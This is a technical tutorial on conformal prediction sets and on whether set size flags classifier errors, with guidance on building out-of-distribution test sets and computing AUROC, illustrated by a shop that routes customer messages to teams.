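Split conformal prediction is the usual version for large models, because it needs no retraining. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, list three ingredients: a trained model, a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training, and a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. The procedure has four steps:

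1. Choose the permitted error rate $\alpha$, for example 0.10.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration examples, compute the score of its true label.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels whose score is at most $\hat q$.

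A common score for classifiers, called LAC, is one minus the softmax probability of the label, $s(x,y) = 1 - p_y$. The name comes from the "least ambiguous" classifiers in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016).

Suppose the shop holds out 19 labelled messages and allows 10% error. Then $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. A label's score is one minus its probability, so if the threshold is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. A message with probabilities (0.48, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07) for billing, delivery, returns and account access gets the set {billing, delivery}, while one with (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) gets only {billing}.

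### Why the sets reach their target

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration messages and the new message could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Messages drawn independently from one unchanging stream satisfy this assumption. The 19 calibration scores and the unknown score of the new message's true label make 20 scores in total. If the 20 messages are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set contains the true label exactly when the unknown score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, which happens when it is among the 18 smallest of the 20 scores. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

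The same argument gives coverage of $k/(n+1)$ for any calibration set, which is why the rule uses $n+1$. Using the 17th smallest of the 19 scores, on the grounds that 90% of 19 is about 17, would give only 85% coverage. With fewer than nine calibration messages, $k$ exceeds $n$, so no score can serve as the threshold and the system has to return every label. If no scores are tied, coverage also cannot exceed $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$, so a large calibration set brings it very close to the target.

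The 90% coverage doesn't depend on the model being good. If the classifier's probabilities were random numbers, the true labels would get high scores, the threshold would rise, and the sets would grow until 90% of them contained the true label. The model's quality affects how large the sets are and which messages get the large ones.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new messages, but the shop has only one calibration set. With 19 independent calibration messages, the shop has about a one in twelve chance of getting a threshold whose long-run coverage is below 80%. With 1,000, which Campos and colleagues consider a reasonable size for most purposes, long-run coverage is between 88% and 92% more than 95 times in 100.

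### One label, or none

A LAC set summarizes the softmax probabilities coarsely. With a cut-off of 0.20, every message with an MSP above 0.80 gets exactly one label, because the other three share less than 0.20, so the set size is the same for an MSP of 0.81 as for 0.99. Four labels allow only five sizes, from zero to four, so ties are common. Size and MSP can rank messages differently, since (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) gives two labels and (0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13) gives one, but both are computed from the same four probabilities.

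If the classifier wrongly assigns "UPI debited, order not showing" to account access with a probability of 0.97, the LAC set contains only account access, just like the set for a routine message about a forgotten password. A conformal set built from softmax probabilities cannot reveal an error when the wrong label has a high softmax probability, because the procedure adds only a cut-off, which is the same for every message.

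*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a network that sorts images into 100 classes. The network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for one image and 0.998 for another. The top label was correct for the first image, but the correct label for the second ranked 27th. A cut-off that treats these two images alike cannot flag the second without also flagging the first.

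A small set does not always mean the model is confident. If the 18th smallest calibration score is 0.40 instead of 0.80, a label needs a probability of at least 0.60 to enter the set. The message with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) still gets one label, but the ambiguous message, with 0.48 for billing and 0.30 for delivery, gets none. Using set size to measure uncertainty would therefore rank the ambiguous message as the least uncertain in the queue.

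Empty sets occur when the classifier is more accurate than the coverage target requires. If its top label is right for 95% of messages, returning only that label already gives 95% coverage, above the shop's 90% target. To bring coverage down to 90%, the procedure raises the cut-off until some messages have no label left. With LAC, these are the messages with the lowest MSP, so an empty set indicates low confidence. The shop can pass these messages to an employee or fill each empty set with the top label. Filling the sets never lowers coverage, but it removes the warning.

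### Sets that adapt to the message

LAC applies one cut-off to easy and hard messages alike. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, proposed adaptive prediction sets, or APS, to correct this. The APS score of a label adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked above it, plus a random share of its own:

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{j:\,p_j > p_y} p_j + U\,p_y,$$

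where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. APS needs a threshold from its own calibration scores. If the probabilities are correct and the calibration set is large, the threshold is close to $1-\alpha$, so take 0.90. With $U = 0.5$, the labels of the ambiguous message score 0.24, 0.63, 0.855 and 0.965, and the first three enter. The labels of the confident message score 0.485, 0.975, 0.985 and 0.995, and only the top one enters.

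APS can make coverage more even across messages than LAC does, but its sets can be larger on average. Suppose 64% of the shop's messages have the confident probabilities, 36% have the ambiguous ones, and the probabilities are correct in both cases. A LAC cut-off of 0.20 covers 97% of the confident messages and 78% of the ambiguous ones (0.48 plus 0.30), which averages to 90%. APS covers 90% of each. On ambiguous messages, it always includes the top two labels and adds the third four times in five. On confident messages, always including the top label would give 97% coverage, above the 90% target, so APS returns an empty set about 7% of the time, whenever $0.97\,U$ exceeds 0.90. The average set has 1.36 labels under LAC and 1.60 under APS.

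An empty set can therefore mean opposite things under LAC and APS. LAC produces empty sets for the messages with the lowest MSP, while APS produces them at random, most often for the messages with the highest MSP.

LAC's smaller sets in the example reflect the general result that LAC gives the smallest sets on average when the probabilities are correct. APS includes more labels to spread coverage evenly. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, consider a user who assigns a penalty of 1 to each label in a set and $1/\lambda$ to a set that misses the truth. Including a label with probability $p$ adds 1 to the total penalty and removes $p/\lambda$ on average, so the label is worth including whenever $p$ is at least $\lambda$. The best rule is therefore a fixed cut-off at $\lambda$, as in LAC. A cut-off of 0.20 suits someone who would accept up to five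 extra labels to avoid one miss.

Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten labels, measuring coverage in the region of inputs where it was worst. With a single cut-off, coverage there fell well below 90% even when the method received the true probabilities. APS reached 90% with the true probabilities, nearly reached it with a support vector classifier's, and fell slightly short with a random forest's. APS needs good probabilities to cover inputs evenly, and a classifier may not produce them for Indian messages. If the classifier wrongly gives a label a probability of 0.97, APS returns that label alone most of the time, as LAC does.

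### An average guarantee and its misreadings

The ranking argument guarantees only marginal coverage, so the 90% guarantee can hold even when coverage is 95% on British messages and only 45% on the rarer Indian ones. The argument assumes that the new message is a random draw from the same mixture as the calibration messages. Once the employee sees that the message mentions a depot in Pune, it can no longer be treated as a random draw from that mixture, since true labels may tend to score higher on such messages. Even the average coverage is guaranteed only if Indian messages make up the same proportion of the calibration set as of new messages. If the calibration set is entirely British, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies in India.

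The shop could achieve conditional coverage by returning all four teams every time, but no useful method can guarantee it for arbitrary data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* credits Vovk, Lei and Wasserman with showing that this guarantee is impossible for an arbitrary continuous distribution. A calibration set will rarely contain even one exact match for a new input, so the user can't infer coverage for that input from results on others without assuming that similar inputs behave alike.

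The shop can get a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage for each true label, by computing one threshold per team from that team's calibration messages and testing each candidate label against its own threshold. Campos and colleagues describe the same method for groups defined by a feature of the input, such as the country. Every group needs its own labelled examples, at least nine for a 10% error rate and far more for a stable threshold. Per-team guarantees would not protect Indian customers, because each team's average can hide low coverage for them, just as the overall average does.

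In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica collects misreadings from medical papers. One is that conformal prediction measures uncertainty for each individual patient. The set does depend on the patient's data, but the 90% coverage rate applies to the population. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) make the same mistake in a technical paper, *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*. They write the guarantee as holding "for all x", which is conditional coverage, but their procedure guarantees only average coverage.

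The nonconformity score measures how badly a label fits an input according to the model, but some readers mistake it for a detector of strange inputs. A strange message gets a low score for its top label if the model predicts that label confidently. Users of methods that handle distribution shift must always specify which shifts to guard against, though some papers present these methods as needing no knowledge of the shift. Jessica also objects to the opposite mistake of dismissing all conformal methods because the simplest one guarantees coverage only on average.

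A 90% coverage target applies to all sets together, so one-label sets can be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages get all four teams and the other 900 get one team each. The four-team sets always contain the right team, so the one-team sets need only 800 successes to bring the total to 900, which makes them right 89% of the time. The gap widens as the share of large sets grows. With 300 four-team sets, the remaining 700 need only 600 successes, or 86%. An employee who acts on one-label sets without checking should measure accuracy on those sets separately.

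### Set size as an error detector

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether larger sets go with wrong predictions, using only image data. They ran seven combinations of dataset and network, each with ten random splits into calibration and test images. They used AUROC to compare how well errors were detected by set size, probability-based scores such as the MSP, and what they call credal measures.

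Credal measures use all possible error levels instead of one. For each label, the system computes a conformal p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own, counting the new example once:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1}.$$

The conformal set contains every label whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$, so it grows as $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0. These sets correspond to a family of probability distributions called a credal set. Generalised Hartley, one measure of the credal set's spread, is the average of $\log_2$ of the set size over all values of $\alpha$. The top label's p-value is first raised to 1 so that no set is empty.

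Suppose the shop's three highest calibration scores are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90. For the ambiguous message, the p-values are 1, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The set has two labels over a range of 0.05, three over another 0.05 and four over the last 0.05. Weighting the base-2 logarithm of each set size by the width of its range gives $0.05 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1.58 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.23$. The confident message has p-values of 1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which give 0.10. The measure can take many more values than set size, so it produces fewer ties.

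With LAC, the AUROC for errors was as follows, in per cent:

| Images (number of labels) | Accuracy | Set size, 1% error | Set size, 5% error | Set size, 10% error | MSP | Generalised Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.4 | 88.7 | 56.3 | 23.6 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 93.2 | 88.5 | 64.9 | 30.2 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Caltech-101 (101) | 88.4 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 57.8 | 82.4 | 89.5 |
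| ImageNetV2, stronger network (1,000) | 68.9 | 74.7 | 81.6 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 68.8 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 63.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| ImageNetV2, weaker network (1,000) | 57.3 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |

The AUROCs of 23.6% and 30.2% are far below the 50% expected from chance because some of the sets are empty. Both networks are right more than 93% of the time, so at 10% permitted error every set has one label or none. The empty sets occur on the least certain images, so correct answers tend to have larger sets than errors do. Replacing each empty set with the top label makes all the sets the same size, and AUROC becomes exactly 50%. Treating empty sets as the most uncertain would give 76.4% and 69.8%, still far below the AUROCs for the MSP.

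No single error level was best for every network. Of the three tested, 10% was the best for the networks with accuracy below 70% and the worst for those above 88%. Chau and colleagues repeated the comparison with APS and two variants, RAPS, which penalises low-ranked labels, and SAPS, which keeps the top probability but replaces the others with their ranks. Across four scores, three error levels and seven combinations of images and network, set size ranked errors less well than the MSP, with a lower AUROC in all 84 comparisons.

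The credal measures recovered much of the loss, but they beat the MSP only under LAC. Their clearest gain was on Caltech-101, where generalised Hartley reached 89.5% against 82.4% for the MSP. But the second-largest softmax probability reached 88.8% on the same images, so most of that gain was available without conformal prediction. Under APS, RAPS and SAPS, the MSP beat every credal measure on all seven combinations.

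Chau and colleagues also tested OOD detection with LAC sets by giving the CIFAR-10 network images from CIFAR-100. After they filled the empty sets, set size had an AUROC of 83% at a permitted error of 1%, 54% at 5% and 50% at 10%, compared with 86% for the MSP. Set size can't indicate unfamiliar inputs or errors once it stops varying.

The evidence on text comes from Mickus and colleagues, who studied the related question of whether signals from models agree on which examples are difficult, and whether they match what people find difficult. They used sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI that many people had labelled, and the sentiment dataset DynaSent. They trained 24 small BERT models and versions of five language models with about a billion parameters each, then averaged LAC set size over each group.

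On SNLI, set size and average entropy ranked the examples almost identically, as expected of two summaries of the same softmax. Their rank correlation was at least 0.9 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Neither closely matched human disagreement, measured by the entropy of people's labels. For the small models on SNLI, the correlation with human disagreement was 0.32 to 0.38 for set size, depending on the permitted error, and 0.39 for average model entropy. On MNLI, the correlations for the small models were all close to zero.

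More importantly for error detection, set size was similar for examples that models easily got right and examples they consistently got wrong. Mickus and colleagues compared set size with measures of difficulty that use the correct label, such as how early in training a model learns an example. Among the examples that most models got wrong, the relationship reversed, and the hardest ones by these measures tended to have smaller sets. The shop's confidently misrouted UPI message would belong in this group.

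For the billion-parameter models on DynaSent, set size at 20% permitted error correlated negatively with human disagreement (−0.13). Mickus and colleagues suspect the small training set was the cause, since the pattern disappeared when they used all the data. Empty sets could also contribute, because a permitted error of 20% is generous for a task with three labels. The study averaged over many models and did not report AUROC for errors, so it cannot show how well a single classifier's set sizes would flag its mistakes.

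### What set size does offer

In theory, set size is firmly linked to uncertainty on average, but not for single inputs. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) summarises a bound from *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) that uses coverage and set size to limit the average entropy of the true label, given the input. A simple version comes from counting the bits needed to state whether the right team is in the set and then which team it is. With 90% coverage, the first statement takes 0.47 bits on average. The second takes $\log_2$ of the set size when the set contains the right team and at most 2 bits when it does not. The total is therefore at most 0.47 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.67 bits if all sets have one label, and at most 1.57 bits if all have two.

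Small sets therefore prove that the messages are, on the whole, predictable, but only if their coverage is confirmed. If the sets stay small on Indian messages while coverage falls to 45%, the 0.67 bits no longer apply, and nobody can detect the drop without labelled Indian messages.

Zhang and Bates connect set size and entropy more exactly. If each label in the set carries a penalty of 1 and each miss a penalty of $1/\lambda$, a label with probability $p$ contributes the smaller of 1 and $p/\lambda$ to the lowest expected penalty. Averaged over all cut-offs $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, this contribution is $p - p \ln p$, and summing over all labels gives one plus the entropy in nats. Entropy therefore reflects every cut-off, while a LAC set uses only one, which is why set size loses so much detail.

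The same analysis justifies using average set size to measure the value of new information. If the shop attached the order record to each message and the average set shrank from 1.9 labels to 1.4 at the same coverage, that reduction of half a label would approximate the information gained, apart from errors due to calibration and an imperfect model. Zhang and Bates checked the theory in 11 classification settings. They describe the size of an individual set as a heuristic measure of uncertainty.

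Sets are also easy to use. An employee who sees {billing, delivery} knows which two teams to consider, whereas an MSP of 0.48 doesn't show how the other 0.52 is divided among the remaining teams. Jessica notes that doctors already work with lists of possible diagnoses and need to rule conditions in or out. Sets are useful in this way even if their size is not a good signal for ranking messages, so the shop can show employees the set and use the MSP to decide whose messages to check first.

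Akhavan Attar and colleagues try to make the sets respond better to difficult inputs by using information that the softmax discards, the overall height of the logits. They measure it with the negative free energy, $-F(x) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 it is 4.19. Subtracting ten from each logit leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers this number to −5.81. They then multiply every nonconformity score by $\ln(1 + e^{-F(x)})$, or by a variant with adjustable steepness. The multiplier is 4.20 for the original logits and 0.003 for the lowered ones. Scores that close to zero would fall under almost any threshold, so the set would include all four labels, indicating that the message is unlike the text the classifier was trained on.

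On familiar images, the change did not affect coverage and made most sets somewhat smaller. With 100 labels and a permitted error of 1%, the average APS set shrank from 25.8 labels to 22.9, but at 10% its size barely changed. The effect on unfamiliar images depended heavily on the underlying score. Akhavan Attar and colleagues gave the network photographs of places instead of the objects it knew. At 10% permitted error, the average APS set grew from 6.2 labels to 86.8, but the average RAPS set grew only from 3.7 to 5.5. None of the network's labels was right for these photographs, so the test measures OOD detection, not errors or coverage. The method would also fail on text that produces large logits for the wrong reason. "The speaker won't pair with my phone" might do this if the classifier reacts strongly to "phone".

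In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, Vellore and Jha (2026) replace the softmax in BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers with distances between the models' internal states. Their score divides a text's average distance to its nearest training examples with the candidate label by its distance to the nearest examples with other labels. Since a method can shrink its sets by leaving out the correct label, they also report how compact the sets are when they contain it. On standard language-understanding tasks, this measure rose by up to 5.4% over softmax-based baselines, and accuracy rose by up to 4.1 percentage points on the smallest model. Neither result tests whether the classifiers make more errors on texts with larger sets.

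The ratio also discards useful information about how far a message is from the training data overall. A message at distance 0.1 from the nearest billing examples and 0.4 from all others has a score of 0.25 for billing. So does a message at distances 0.2 and 0.8, although it is twice as far from everything in the training data. An unfamiliar message can therefore still get a one-label set if it lies much closer to one team's messages than to the rest.

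## Choosing unfamiliar text for the test

To learn how a signal behaves on unfamiliar text, a developer has to run it on such text and check the answers, and the result depends heavily on which text they pick. Published benchmarks are a weak guide, so the shop will have to assemble its own test. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 uncertainty methods for large language models and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used. Only two benchmarks, both made from real Google searches, combined a real application, realistic inputs and questions that people find difficult. Nearly half of the methods that learn from labelled examples had not been tested under distribution shift.

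### Listing the expected changes

The first step is to list how future messages may differ from two years of British messages about kitchen goods. They may cover a new topic (smart speakers), use a different register (hurried abbreviations typed on a phone), come from a later period (with a new courier or payment system), or be in another language or dialect (Indian English, or Hindi mixed with English). Some customers may also attack the system, for example by wording a complaint so that it reaches the team that pays refunds fastest. The model's settings should stay fixed, because a different sampling temperature or numerical precision changes the scores even on identical text.

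*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) sorts such changes by which probability changes. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of messages and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a label given the message, covariate shift changes only $p(x)$, as when more messages mention Pune. In other cases $p(y \mid x)$ changes. The paper's example is "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the shop moved refunds from billing to returns, the right label for many messages would change while the text stayed the same, and no signal computed from the text alone could detect the change.

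Hupkes and colleagues call a change in $p(y \mid x)$ "label shift". *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) uses nearly the same name for a change in how often each label occurs, such as a surge of returns after a sale. Because the names are so similar, comparing papers requires checking the formula.

Deliberate attacks need a separate test. The shop can sample messages to estimate how often customers mention Indian payment systems. But an attacker picks a message because the system fails on it, so the failure rate depends on the attacker's effort and knowledge. Averaging the two failure rates would not give an accurate measure of either. Artificial edits, such as adding "and true is true" to a sentence, can help isolate one weakness but don't resemble what customers write.

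### Messages with and without a right label

Next, the developer separates messages that still have a right label from those that fit no team, like the one about the speaker that won't pair. The developer can count errors only in the first group. Every answer in the second group is wrong, so that group can be used only to measure OOD detection.

Mixing the groups can make a poor signal look good. Suppose 500 Indian messages have a valid label and the classifier gets 50 of them wrong. The developer adds 500 technical questions that no team handles, so any label for them is wrong and the total rises to 550 errors. A signal that flags all the technical questions and none of the 50 misrouted messages catches 91% of the errors, but it doesn't help with the messages the shop could have routed.

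A "none of the above" label gives the classifier a correct answer for text that fits no other label, so its answers on that text can be scored in the usual way. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options, both with and without such a label. In one test, half of the requests matched none of 15 listed types, but the models could choose "none of the above". Another test deleted the correct option from familiar questions, so every answer was wrong.

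When the test text comes from another source, its labels may not match. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, paired datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of them had three labels (entailment, neutral, contradiction) and the other had two, so they counted neutral and contradiction together as "non-entailment". With merged labels, a confusion between neutral and contradiction no longer counts as an error. If the Indian office sorts messages into a "payments and refunds" category that spans billing and returns, someone has to relabel those messages by hand. The same people should label a sample from both countries, or differences between labellers will look like errors caused by the shift.

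### Near and far tiers

A signal may work on slightly unfamiliar text and fail on very unfamiliar text, so the test needs at least two tiers. A near tier changes one thing, for example by using Indian messages about kettles. A far tier changes several, for example by using messages in mixed Hindi and English about smart speakers. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tests detectors of machine-written text in a similar way, first changing only the topic and then switching to another benchmark, where both the topics and the text generators may differ. The detectors' performance fell in both tests, but by different amounts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) controls how unfamiliar the text is by putting typos into a chosen percentage of the words in simple stories.

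People can badly misjudge how different two sets of natural text are. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, split English prompts from real users by time, user group and place. They measured the overlap between groups with MAUVE, a score computed from text embeddings, where a lower value means a larger shift. It averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places. They also fine-tuned models on one group of prompts and had GPT-4o compare them with models fine-tuned on the target group. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average. That figure measures the benefit of matching training data and is not an error rate.

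Text can also differ greatly from the training data without causing more errors. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on short film reviews, and its accuracy was 93.8% on those reviews and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, although a simple word-count model could tell the two datasets apart almost perfectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports the same pattern and suggests that Yelp's longer texts contain more cues. On another pair of datasets, which also counts as out-of-distribution, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%, leaving many more errors for an uncertainty signal to catch.

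Yuan, Chen and colleagues considered most earlier tests too easy and built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks, which they describe in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023). Each task has one large in-distribution dataset and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. For sentiment, models train on Amazon reviews and are tested on datasets such as SemEval and DynaSent. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), the selection favoured datasets that differed in meaning from the in-distribution one and on which a baseline model did much worse. This choice produces many errors, but it also makes BOSS results overstate the harm from an ordinary shift.

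A fall in accuracy may also mean that the new text is harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, a study of more than 14,000 shifts, therefore recommends two comparisons. Suppose the shop's classifier is right on 90% of British messages and 75% of Indian ones. This 15-point fall is the "source drop". If a classifier trained on Indian messages is right on only 78% of them, the "target drop" is 3 points, and most of the fall comes from difficulty. The study found that difficulty often explains a large source drop. The shop still wants to catch those errors, but training on Indian messages would remove few of them.

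The newer benchmark by Saeed and colleagues has ten shifted test environments, covering new subject areas, altered label frequencies, requests that fit none of the listed options, and reworded or reordered options. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was right on 91% of familiar questions, 55% of banking requests with 77 possible labels, and 92% of news articles with moderately altered label frequencies. An average over all ten environments would hide this range, so results should be reported separately for each tier.

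### Keeping the final test text unseen

The shop should divide its labelled messages before comparing any signals:

| Messages | Use |
|---|---|
| British, first part | Train the classifier |
| British, second part | Correct the scores and set a first threshold |
| A known shift, such as a trial in Ireland | Compare signals and adjust the threshold |
| British, third part, and an unseen shift, such as India | Measure the result once |

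All messages from one customer should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise, one complaint about a parcel could end up in the training data and another about the same parcel in the test data, which would make the test too easy.

This design follows Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and used five other datasets as shifts. In each experiment, one dataset was the known shift and another was the unseen shift. They averaged the results over all 20 combinations so that the outcome would not depend on one lucky pairing. They trained a small model to predict whether an answer was correct, using 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the known shift, then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the unseen shift.

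At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56.1% of the test questions with this predictor, 53.7% if the predictor had learned from SQuAD alone, and 48.2% with the MSP. Examples of one shift thus helped somewhat with a different one. The thresholds were chosen to give 80% accuracy on the test questions themselves, so these figures compare how well the signals rank answers. A threshold fixed in advance might miss that target.

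Tuning on the final test text makes the result too optimistic, because the developer partly selects for luck. Suppose 20 signals each catch 80% of errors in the long run, and the test contains 15 errors. If the signals' successes are independent, there is a 97% chance that the best signal catches at least 14 errors (93%). The shop would choose that signal and expect it to catch 93% of errors in new messages, but it would catch 80% on average. Real signals catch many of the same errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

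Tuning on Indian messages also limits the test result to a shift for which the shop already has labelled examples, so the result is weak evidence about the next unfamiliar market. After the final test, the shop can reasonably use the Indian messages to reset its threshold, but it then needs fresh ones to check the new setting. Saeed and colleagues handled this problem well. After seeing their test results, they noticed that applying the stricter of two thresholds to every input broke the error limit least often. They reported this rule as a finding that still needs confirmation instead of adding it to their method.

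### What is unfamiliar to a large language model

The shop can search the messages it used to train its own classifier. It usually can't search a large language model's training data, because many developers don't disclose it. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the size of the training data also makes it hard to define what a model has not seen. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim that training and test text differ without checking.

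*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also defines unfamiliarity separately for each stage of training, including the initial training on general text and the later training on instructions. A coding request in an odd format may resemble the general text but not the instructions. If so, a model that fails is more likely to have had trouble following the request than to lack the necessary knowledge.

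The practical solution is to state what the text is unfamiliar to. The shop always knows which messages it used to set its threshold, so Indian messages are out-of-distribution for a British threshold whatever the model has read. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise defines the detection task relative to a given list of known classes. The claim that a model has never seen certain text is much harder to support, and researchers rely on substitutes:

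- **Later dates.** Text written after training ended was not in the training data, but a complaint about a late parcel may read the same in any year. Providers also update their models, and a model with web search can find new text.
- **Rare specialties.** The training data may include textbooks and journals on obscure subjects. The questions are often hard as well as rare, so the cause of an error is unclear.
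- **Low-resource languages.** A model may know the answer from English sources, especially if the test is a translated English benchmark. Bad translations also produce wrong labels.
- **Private documents.** The exact text is probably new to the model, but an internal refund policy can closely resemble thousands of public ones. Outsiders cannot check the results, and some online services may keep the documents for later training.

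Another approach is to invent the subject matter. Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, used ALCUNA, a dataset of questions about artificial entities, for their unfamiliar text. They gave "I don't know" the highest mark, so the test was closer to recognising questions the model cannot answer than to detecting ordinary mistakes. They used two well-known public datasets for their familiar text but did not check whether the model had trained on them.

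Public benchmarks are the weakest substitute, because their questions and answers may have leaked into the training data. A model can then recall an answer with justified confidence, and a signal that works on remembered questions may fail on new ones. To avoid this, *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generates 2,912 new test items, although these can also leak once published. Even a benchmark that hasn't leaked can become familiar. *LAION-C* reports that the blurred and compressed pictures in an older image benchmark are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images, which already include such defects. BOSS uses public datasets from 2023 and earlier, so it probably has the same problem with current language models.

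When a model's training data are public, a developer can check whether the test text is unfamiliar to it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, makes this check only on models with transparent training data. A similar check on an open model gives only indirect evidence about a closed one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. The shop's test should therefore use the same instructions and message format as the live system.

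### How many examples the test needs

The precision of the share of errors caught depends on the number of errors, not the number of examples. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of messages, 300 labelled messages contain about 15 errors, and chance alone could easily make it 8 or 23. Suppose there are 15 and the signal flags 12 of them, or 80%. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% interval with ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ that satisfy

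$$\sum_{i=12}^{15}\binom{15}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{15-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{12}\binom{15}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{15-i}=0.025.$$

The lower end of the interval is the catch rate at which the signal would catch 12 or more of the 15 errors only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would catch 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These rates are 52% and 96%, so the signal might miss anywhere from one in 25 errors to almost half of them. Even if it caught all 15, the lower end would be 78%.

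| Errors in the test | Messages needed at 5% error | Messages needed at 20% error | 95% interval if the signal catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 75 | 52% to 96% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 250 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 500 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 76% to 84% |

Each tier needs enough errors of its own. A far tier often needs fewer test messages, because the classifier makes more mistakes there. The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the share of errors flagged, because most answers are correct. If the signal flags 57 of the 285 correct answers among the 300 messages, or 20%, the interval runs from about 16% to 25%.

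Labelling only the low-confidence messages would find errors faster, but it would leave out the confident errors that the signal misses, so the share of errors caught would look too high. Running the same messages through several trained copies of a model doesn't solve the problem either, because the runs share test items. For this reason, Saeed and colleagues treated the counts from their 27 results, which covered nine environments and three training runs, as descriptive.

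Small samples limit thresholds in the same way. The shop needs at least 45 answers without a mistake to show with 90% confidence that the error rate among answered messages is below 5%, since $0.95^{45}$ is just under 0.10. Saeed and colleagues had between 60 and 350 answered examples for this check, so a threshold passed only if its observed error rate was below about 2% to 3%. No threshold passed in four of six runs.

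## Measuring whether a signal catches errors

A finished test leaves the shop with a list of messages, each with a confidence score and a mark for right or wrong routing. Researchers summarise such lists with several different measures, and a signal can do well on one and badly on another. Ten invented predictions, sorted by confidence, are enough to compute the common ones by hand:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
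|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Routing | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

### Measures of ranking

AUROC compares every right prediction with every wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

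Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. All seven right predictions have higher confidence than the errors at ranks 9 and 10, which gives 14 pairs in the correct order. Only one right prediction ranks above the error at rank 2, which brings the total to 15, so AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71.

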